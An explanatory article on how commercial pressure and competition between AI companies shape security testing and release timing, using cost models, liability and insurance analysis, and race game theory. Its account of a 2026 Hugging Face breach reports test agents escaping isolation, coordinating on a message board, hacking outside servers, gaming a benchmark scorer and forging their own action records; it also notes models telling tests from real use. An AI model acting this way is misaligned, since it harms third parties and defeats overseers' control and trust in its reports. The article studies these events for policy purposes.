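# Incentive Conflicts Between AI Companies and Governments over Security: Commercial Pressure, Competition and Release Deadlines

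## What an incentive conflict over AI security is

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also test them and decide when to release them to customers. Some of these models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, so the release date affects people who have never dealt with the company. For example, an attacker can use a model to steal patient records from a hospital that never bought it.

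An incentive conflict exists when a company's most profitable choice differs from the best choice for the public, even if the company and the public agree on the facts. The choice may be about a release date or a security budget.

A hypothetical case shows how such a conflict arises. A company has a model ready to launch. Its managers and the government's experts, the latter assumed here to want only what is best for the public, agree that launching today carries a 10% chance of a wave of attacks costing $2 billion, and that four more weeks of tests and repairs would lower the chance to 4%. Waiting would therefore reduce the expected damage by $120 million (6% of $2 billion). It would cost the company $40 million in profit, and it would cost customers $20 million because they would get a useful product a month late. The net benefit to everyone, including the company, would be $60 million.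 But the company would pay only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. Waiting would save it $12 million and cost it $40 million, so it does best to launch today.

The company and the public want different launch dates only if waiting would prevent between $60 million and $400 million in expected damage. Above $400 million, the company's tenth of the damage would exceed the $40 million it would lose by waiting, so it would choose to wait. Below $60 million, the public would also be better off with a launch today. The range widens as the company's share of the damage shrinks. The same calculation applies when a company decides how much to spend on security rather than how long to wait.

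### Disagreement, incompetence and deceit

An insecure release can also result from a disagreement about the facts. A company's testers may believe that a model cannot break into a well-maintained network, while the government's testers believe that it can. An experiment that both sides trusted would lead them to the same release date. Such disputes can easily arise. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that evidence on the risks emerges slowly, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

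Incompetence is different from an incentive conflict. A company might sincerely intend to hold a model back until it has passed a full test, but an engineer gives the model the wrong tools, the model scores low, and the company releases a model it would otherwise have held back. Real tests have had similar gaps. In the version history of its safety framework (a company's policy on which capabilities require which safeguards), Anthropic (2026) records that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods used to get a model to show the most it can do.

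In a case of deceit, a company's managers tell the government that a model cannot break into a bank, though they know from their own tests that it can.

An incentive conflict ends only when the costs change or someone else makes the decision. This distinguishes it from disagreement, which better evidence settles, from incompetence, which training and staff reduce, and from deceit, which inspections with penalties deter. In practice these problems overlap, since a manager who loses money by waiting has a reason to doubt an alarming result or to leave the test team short of people. A short or careless test is therefore weak evidence of an incentive conflict. The evidence is stronger if the people who decided knew the risk and decided differently when they had less to lose by waiting.

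### Three meanings of "security"

Security covers three tasks, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats as separate risks for an auditor to check. One is protecting the company's own systems, above all the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person among the protections for unreleased models' weights.

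Another task is stopping users from attacking others with a model. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, describes three ways to do this, which are training the model to refuse, catching suspicious use in time, and restricting access to people the company trusts. OpenAI plans separately for a model that causes harm without an attacker directing it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Safeguards against this kind of harm include evidence that the model follows instructions, close oversight of its actions, and a system design that prevents it from reaching outside systems.

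The tasks differ in who suffers when the company fails at them. A company has a strong reason of its own to guard its weights, because a thief would take its most valuable property, while attacks that customers carry out with its models mostly hurt third parties.

They also differ in timing. Customers can attack only once they have access, so a later launch postpones that harm. A thief, or a model acting by itself, can do damage months before launch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) quotes a post by Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Delaying a launch does not by itself reduce the risk of theft or escape, and it may lengthen the time that a dangerous model spends in test systems.

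### The parties

Developers pay for tests and safeguards and earn the revenue from a launch. Investors supply the money for computers and staff, and their returns depend on the company's growth. Investors rarely choose the release date, but the managers who do need their money.

External evaluators are organisations outside the company that test its models. METR and Apollo Research are two of the best known. They depend on the developers for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies let testers in voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". Brundage and colleagues also note that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026.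 Their staff work inside the company with continuing access close to an employee's. The arrangement has protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also test frontier models. The US center began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Most entries in NIST's news list still use the name CAISI.

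CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, including in cybersecurity. None of the tasks NIST lists for CAISI lets it block a release, though other parts of a government may have legal powers that a testing body lacks.

### From training to launch

Companies differ in the details and often run several steps at once, but the usual order is as follows.

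| Step | What the company does | Who can stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trains the model in isolated computer systems | Company management |
| Internal tests | Measures dangerous capabilities and looks for unsafe behaviour | Company management, and safety staff if they have a veto |
| External tests | Gives evaluators or a government body access for a limited time | Company management; the testers can only warn |
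| Safeguards | Adds refusals, monitoring and limits on access, then tries to defeat them | The chief executive or a delegate |
| System card | Publishes a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards | Company management; outsiders read the card when the model is already out |
| Release | Opens the model to customers | The chief executive, and the board if it steps in |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has staff compile the results of automated tests into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group either judges whether the model has reached a capability that calls for special safeguards or asks for deeper research. If the model has reached one, the group reviews a second report on the safeguards, and can then recommend a launch, more evidence or stronger protection. OpenAI says the group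 will try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

All of these are recommendations. The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outsiders' views. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to connect its safeguards across training and deployment.

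Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether the company's assessment of catastrophic risk is adequate and what follows for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. The risk reports containing these assessments come out every three to six months rather than with each model, although a significantly more capable model requires a separate analysis.

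Checks have begun to take place before a model's launch. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, that tests whether the model behaves as intended and can block its use inside the company. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Both measures are relevant to theft and to models that act on their own, because a check on release day comes too late for those risks. Most such risk management is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of it into law.

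### The argument in six premises

The case that incentive conflicts make frontier AI less secure runs like this:

1. Most of the loss from an insecure release falls on outsiders.
2. Delay costs the company money, and rivals raise that cost.
3. The people who set release dates answer to those costs.
4. Testing and defence therefore get less time and money than they need.
5. Companies' own promises do not reliably correct this.
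6. Governments have interests of their own and may not correct it either.

Economists call a loss that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an external cost. In the invented case, nine tenths of the damage was external. Competition means that a delay can lose sales, because a customer who would wait a month for a sole supplier can buy from a rival the same day. For a conflict to arise, those lost sales must also affect the person who picks the release date, which they might not if the board rewarded managers for security and ignored growth. Anthropic concedes that it faces this tension, saying that work on its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

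This reasoning implies that companies do too little testing and defence, but that inference can fail. Suppose that, in the invented case, lawsuits and lost trust made the company bear half of the damage instead of a tenth. Waiting would then save it $60 million and cost it $40 million, so it would choose the same release date as the public.

Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do are weakest when competition is strongest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still promises to delay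 in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, but it no longer commits to meeting on its own the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

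Governments can have mixed aims too, unlike the government in the invented case, which served only the public. NIST charges CAISI with testing models for security risks, but also with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. An official who wants both safe models and a winning national industry may find that a long delay serves only one of those aims. Developers still look to governments for help. In October 2026, OpenAI called for "government interventions that shift incentives" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

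If all six premises hold, companies will release some frontier models sooner, and protect them less well, than the public would choose given the same facts. In that case, neither the companies' promises nor governments acting on their present interests will reliably close the gap.

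## Who pays for an insecure release, and who pays for delay

### External costs in computer security

Engineers and economists studied external costs in computer security long before frontier models existed. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge engineer Ross Anderson argued that many systems are insecure because the people who could protect them do not suffer when the protection fails. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain the customer generally had to prove the bank wrong. British banks therefore had less reason to be careful, and they suffered more fraud than American banks despite spending more on security.

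Anderson also explained why software companies ship products before they are secure. Many programs become more useful as more people use them, so the seller that attracts customers first tends to keep the market. This makes it more profitable to launch early and repair the product later. Anderson and Tyler Moore added in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that buyers cannot easily tell secure software from insecure software, so they will not pay more for security. The problem is worse with frontier models because many of the people at risk are not buyers.

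*The Economics of Information Security Investment*, by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), concludes that a company should keep spending on security until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. In the two families of cases they studied, this spending never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the loss the company would expect with no extra protection. Later researchers found other cases in which the limit fails.

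The original model counts only the company's own loss. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended it to losses that fall on others. They found that the best level of spending for society exceeds the best level for the company by at most 37% of the expected external loss. For example, if a company expects to lose $10 million and outsiders $90 million, the company would spend at most $3.7 million based on its own losses, while the limit for society is $37 million.

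### The best testing time

A similar calculation shows how long to test a model before release. Suppose that a model released without testing has a probability p₀ of causing a loss L, and that testers find and fix flaws at a steady rate k. After T weeks, the probability has fallen to p₀·e^(−kT). If each week of delay costs c, the total expected cost is

cT + L·p₀·e^(−kT)

One more week costs c and lowers the expected loss by about k·L·p₀·e^(−kT). Early on, the saving is usually larger than the cost, but it shrinks as testers remove the risk. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

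T = (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·L/c)

If k·p₀·L is smaller than c, the formula gives a negative number. In that case, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, so the best testing time is zero.

The following numbers are invented. Let p₀ be 20% and k be 0.25, so testing halves the remaining risk about every 2.8 weeks. An accident would cost $20 billion in total, of which the company would pay $2 billion.

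| Whose costs count | Cost of delay per week | Loss | Best testing time | Risk left at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.8 weeks | 10% |
| The company's, with a strong rival | $100 million | $2 billion | None | 20% |
| Everyone's, if users lose nothing by waiting | $50 million | $20 billion | 12 weeks | 1% |
| Everyone's, if users lose a lot by waiting | $500 million | $20 billion | 2.8 weeks | 10% |

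When the company decides alone, it tests for 2.8 weeks. If users lose nothing by waiting, the public would prefer 12 weeks. Stopping at 2.8 weeks instead of 12 saves about $460 million in delay costs but adds $1.8 billion in expected damage.

If a rival doubles the company's cost of delay, the company cuts its testing time to zero, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Much of that extra cost is not a loss to the public, because when a customer buys from the rival instead of waiting, the rival gains the revenue the company loses.

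The public does lose the benefit that users go without during a delay. In the last row of the table, that benefit brings the public's cost of delay to $500 million a week. The company would then pay a tenth of the damage and a tenth of the cost of delay, so it would choose the same testing time as the public. If delay cost the public $1 billion a week, the public would want no testing at all, and the company's 2.8 weeks would be too long.

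In this model, a company tests too little when its share of the damage is smaller than its share of the cost of delay. An external cost alone is therefore not enough to create a conflict. Showing that companies release AI models too early requires estimating both shares.

There is some reason to think that companies' share of the cost of delay is small. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the gains from their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If frontier models follow that pattern, users may lose far more from a delay than the company does. But his estimate covers the whole life of an innovation. A customer who waits a month for a new model can usually keep working with the old one, or with a rival's. Close competition therefore raises the company's cost of delay while lowering the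 public's, so the conflict should be sharpest where several companies sell similar models. (A rival's equally dangerous model can also reduce what a delay achieves, which matters in formal models of races.)

### What a week of delay costs in practice

OpenAI's revenue gives a rough idea of the scale. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion, or about $385 million a week. A late launch puts only part of that at risk, because customers keep paying for existing models. The invented company's $50 million a week would be about 13% of the $385 million.

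Spending plans are larger. Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was now telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, still more than $2 billion a week if spread evenly over five years. A company owes this money whether or not it launches on time, so the weekly cost of delay should not include it. The spending matters because a company that spends several times its revenue depends on investors, and a late model can make its next funding round more expensive.

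OpenAI and Anthropic both spent 2026 preparing to go public. In June, Fortune (2026) described a race between them and said Anthropic appeared to have filed its confidential papers first. Anthropic listed on 19 November. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the company sold about $81 billion of shares and that the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that value, a 1% fall in the share price costs shareholders $17.5 billion, 350 times the weekly cost of delay in the example. Investors' expectations about the next model can therefore matter far more than the sales lost while it is late.

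A stock market listing also makes accidents more expensive. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says a failure by an AI agent could hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. Whether a listed company tests its models for longer than a private one depends on whether a breach or a late release would lower its share price more.

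Anthropic has some legal room to accept lower profits because it is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that this legal form requires it to balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of advanced AI. The requirement does not specify how much profit the company should give up for a safer release.

### The Hugging Face breach

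The best-documented case of an AI company's security failure harming an outsider is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that its customers' models have. Copies of the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks by themselves with software tools. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they needed to install software packages, and they all fetched them from one shared store, JFrog's Artifactory program.

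Agents had been misusing the store for two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in the store during training, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store and scanned the internal network | Staff investigated an alert, linked it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
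| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | Took it offline, blocked the known flaws, told JFrog about the vulnerability and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July | Asked Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, whether its data was safe; connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July |

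The agents found Hugging Face passwords and access keys that users had accidentally exposed online. They then uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers leak information and run the agents' commands when processing it. OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 production servers. The agents also took control of at least one underlying machine, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for other internal systems. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

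The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

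Some of the programs in ExploitGym could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving the tasks. They expected the automatic scorer to check the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the flags would have passed. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

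The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined in because it might help the group. Some also forged parts of the record of their own actions. METR found forged entries in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. These entries all appeared to be small trials, though METR may have missed better forgeries.

METR's agreement with OpenAI limited its inquiry to the agents' behaviour and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says it flagged any removal that affected its conclusions. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

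### Who paid for the breach

Hugging Face did the emergency work. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists, with staff working around the clock. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead.

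Hugging Face has not published what the hack cost it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. TechSpot reports that he wanted it to build defences and chose not to sue, so the sum does not measure the damage.

OpenAI's own costs are better known. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's investigation used 3 million hours of processor time, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. Some of that may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also paused training for two weeks and adopted new controls that add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training.

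On these figures, OpenAI may well have paid more than its victim, which counts against the claim that outsiders bear most of the loss. But the damage was small partly by luck. The agents were looking for information about a test, and Hugging Face caught them within days. Someone who wanted to extort money or destroy data could have done far more damage with the same access. The hypothetical $20 billion accident is a better guide to what worries governments, and no company has yet had to pay for an accident like that.

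The breach is also weaker evidence of an incentive conflict than it first appears. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were using the store to get around the network, and they let the test continue. Stopping it would have delayed some research. But OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage, so no launch date depended directly on it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how important the message board was. That suggests poor judgement or poor communication at least as much as commercial pressure.

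After the failure had become public and expensive, OpenAI accepted a two-week pause and a lasting increase in computing costs. A company would act this way if it had previously borne too little of the cost of security failures, but also if it had just learned that its models were more dangerous than it had thought. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

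The testing-time formula assumes that testing itself harms nobody, but this case shows that it can. Suppose that, in the invented example, each week of testing in a leaky system exposed outsiders to $450 million of expected damage. The public's weekly cost would rise from $50 million to $500 million, and its best testing time would fall from 12 weeks to 2.8. Securing the test system would be better than shortening the tests, because it would allow the full 12 weeks.

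### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic, Meta and Google also found that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to hide their actions.

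OpenAI had tried to block its agents' internet access but they broke through, while Anthropic had left a connection open by mistake. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Forlini notes that Anthropic found its first three cases when it checked its records after the Hugging Face breach. Any company could have checked earlier, but several found their own incidents only after OpenAI's became public, which suggests that they had little reason to look before then.

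### Reputation and customers

The conflict would disappear if lost customers, damaged reputations and lawsuits already made companies bear enough of the loss.

Reputation matters to OpenAI. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the breach to affect the price of its planned share sale, and the company said in August that it would slow model development, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

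Customers are a less reliable source of pressure. OpenAI says the breach had no effect on its customers' data or the products they use, so a customer who cared only about good service had no reason to leave. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, builds his analysis on the distinction between products that harm their buyers, who can punish the seller, and products that harm other people, where the market provides much less discipline.

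Reputation is also a weak incentive when every company has the same problem. A customer who left OpenAI over the breach would have found similar incidents at its main competitors. Trout adds that a disaster on the scale of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the reputation of the whole industry. The company responsible would bear only part of that damage, and careful companies would suffer for its mistakes.

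Investors did not treat the incidents as disqualifying. Anthropic had disclosed all four of its own incidents by early September and still completed a record share sale in November, though the price might have been higher without them.

### Liability

Courts could make companies pay directly. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do, and it wants the court to stop them from hacking again. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

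California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

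These are allegations, and the two sides disagree on basic facts. The complaint says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led it to the connection, and that it then told Hugging Face.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the Hugging Face breach was an unusually serious case of a common problem.

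The lawsuit's effect on OpenAI's calculation would depend on the remedy. California is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, far less than the cost of OpenAI's own investigation. If the court instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how the company tests its models could matter more than either sum.

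A company's share of the loss stays low partly because the victim has to know whom to sue. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it, and the two companies made the connection only by comparing stolen credentials. A hospital attacked by a criminal who used a commercial model may never learn which model it was. It is also unclear, as Forlini points out, whether courts will treat agents as an extension of the company that runs them.

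A company also cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when its assets are too small to cover the harm it causes. Anthropic could probably survive a $20 billion judgment at its November value, but a smaller developer might not, and the harm from a large enough disaster could exceed any company's assets. Trout adds that a company may expect the government to rescue it, which limits what it stands to lose.

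Better liability rules would not remove the pressure from rivals. If the invented company had to pay the whole $20 billion, it would test for 12 weeks, as long as the public would want. If a rival then doubled the company's cost of delay, it would test for 9.2 weeks. That is still much better than the zero weeks it would choose if it paid only $2 billion.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is meant to deal with losses too large for one company to pay. It can also make companies more careful, or less so.

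Insurance makes companies less careful if its price does not depend on how they behave, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose the hypothetical company is liable for the full $20 billion and insures 90% of it at a fixed price. It then risks only $2 billion of its own money, so it tests for 2.8 weeks, as it would if the law held it liable for only that amount. If the insurer instead monitors the tests and lowers its price as the risk falls, the company saves money by testing for longer and returns to 12 weeks.

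Trout asks when the second effect is stronger than the first. Insurers can charge risky companies more, leave them to pay part of each loss, inspect their practices, refuse to cover them, or fund safety research. They have sometimes done this well, but they have also set prices too low to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout thinks insurance is most promising for rare catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, because that is where markets discipline companies least and managers are most likely to underestimate the danger.

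Trout does not expect a suitable insurance market for frontier AI to develop without government help. He proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover them all, perhaps one that the developers owned jointly. With no competitor, it would have no reason to cut prices or relax its inspections to win clients. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since it would still bear the risk itself. Trout thinks a broad requirement covering many small risks would do less good.

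Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research. He considers several objections to his proposal, including the difficulty of pricing unfamiliar risks and the danger that insurance will replace direct regulation. Pricing is a serious problem. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but for AI it has only a few months of test incidents from a few companies, and the models change with every release.

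Insurance also depends on liability. Insurers base premiums on the losses their clients might have to pay for, so damage that nobody can successfully sue over does not affect the premium. Compulsory insurance would do little for a hospital that could not identify the model used against it. Trout finds that insurance works best alongside rules that make the developer pay even without proof of fault, or that direct all claims to the developer alone.

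## How rivalry between companies affects testing

In the testing-time formula, a rival matters only because it raises the company's cost of delay. But the rival is also choosing a release date, and its choice depends on what it expects the company to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent choices, distinguishes two situations that need different remedies but look the same from outside, because companies rush their tests in both.

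### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance problems

Suppose two companies, A and B, have similar models ready, and each can either finish its tests or launch early. If only one launches early, it takes $40 million in profit from the other. Attackers need only one unsafe model, so one early launch does as much damage as two. Most of the damage falls on outsiders, but assume each company also loses $10 million because customers lose trust in AI and governments restrict the whole industry. Each cell gives A's result and then B's, in millions of dollars.

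| Shared cost of $10 million | B finishes its tests | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its tests | 0, 0 | −50, 30 |
| A launches early | 30, −50 | −10, −10 |

Company A does better by launching early whatever B does. It makes $30 million instead of nothing if B tests, and loses $10 million instead of $50 million if B launches early. The same is true for B, so both launch early and lose $10 million each, although both would have done better by testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait would do little to prevent an early launch, because each company gains by breaking its promise even if it is sure the other will wait.

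Now let the shared cost be $100 million per company.

| Shared cost of $100 million | B finishes its tests | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its tests | 0, 0 | −140, −60 |
| A launches early | −60, −140 | −100, −100 |

If company A is sure that company B will test, A should test too. If A expects B to launch early, A should also launch early, because the damage will happen anyway and waiting would only lose it sales. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Companies in this position may race only because they distrust each other. They would stop without penalties if each could reliably see what the other was doing.

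The game changes from one type to the other when the shared cost reaches $40 million, which equals the profit from being first. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, derives a similar threshold for a race to build superintelligent AI. If winning has value W and a disaster means a loss of D for everyone, racing against a rival who has paused is worthwhile only while the probability of disaster is below W/(W + D). Someone who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should therefore stop racing if the rival also stops and the probability of disaster is above 10%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

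### Models with many companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the problem. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team's project succeeds with probability s, in which case the team gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e, the "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

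Assume that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε gains and loses as follows:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by ε.

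The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(e·n), capped at 1 (full safety). With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), two teams choose full safety, but five teams face a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues unexpectedly found that the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the second team allows, which is few if the second team is close behind. Published benchmark scores give frontier companies a good deal of this information about one another.

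*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental work. Each firm divides a budget between speed and safety. In the model, as more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. In her university's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of the extra money on precautions.

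These economists are more hopeful about restraint by a single firm. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Much depends on whether competitors believe the commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause, so rivals now have some reason to doubt any such promise.

### Racing and pacing over time

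Companies watch each other and adjust their safety levels over time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can at any moment change how fast they advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm has advanced beyond what safety knowledge covers, and the danger can grow as the firm moves further ahead of it.

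When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, only pacing is stable, meaning the leader holds back until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either can persist, as in an assurance problem. Faster progress in safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing.

As a simplified example, suppose that profits grow by 8% a year if both firms race, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. Pacing development to match safety knowledge would then reduce profit growth by 4 percentage points a year. The firms are better off pacing together only if racing carries a risk of ruin above 4% a year. If the risk is 2%, even a perfectly enforced agreement to slow down would make both firms poorer. Better communication between them would not help in that case, because their shared interest in racing would conflict with the public's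 interest.

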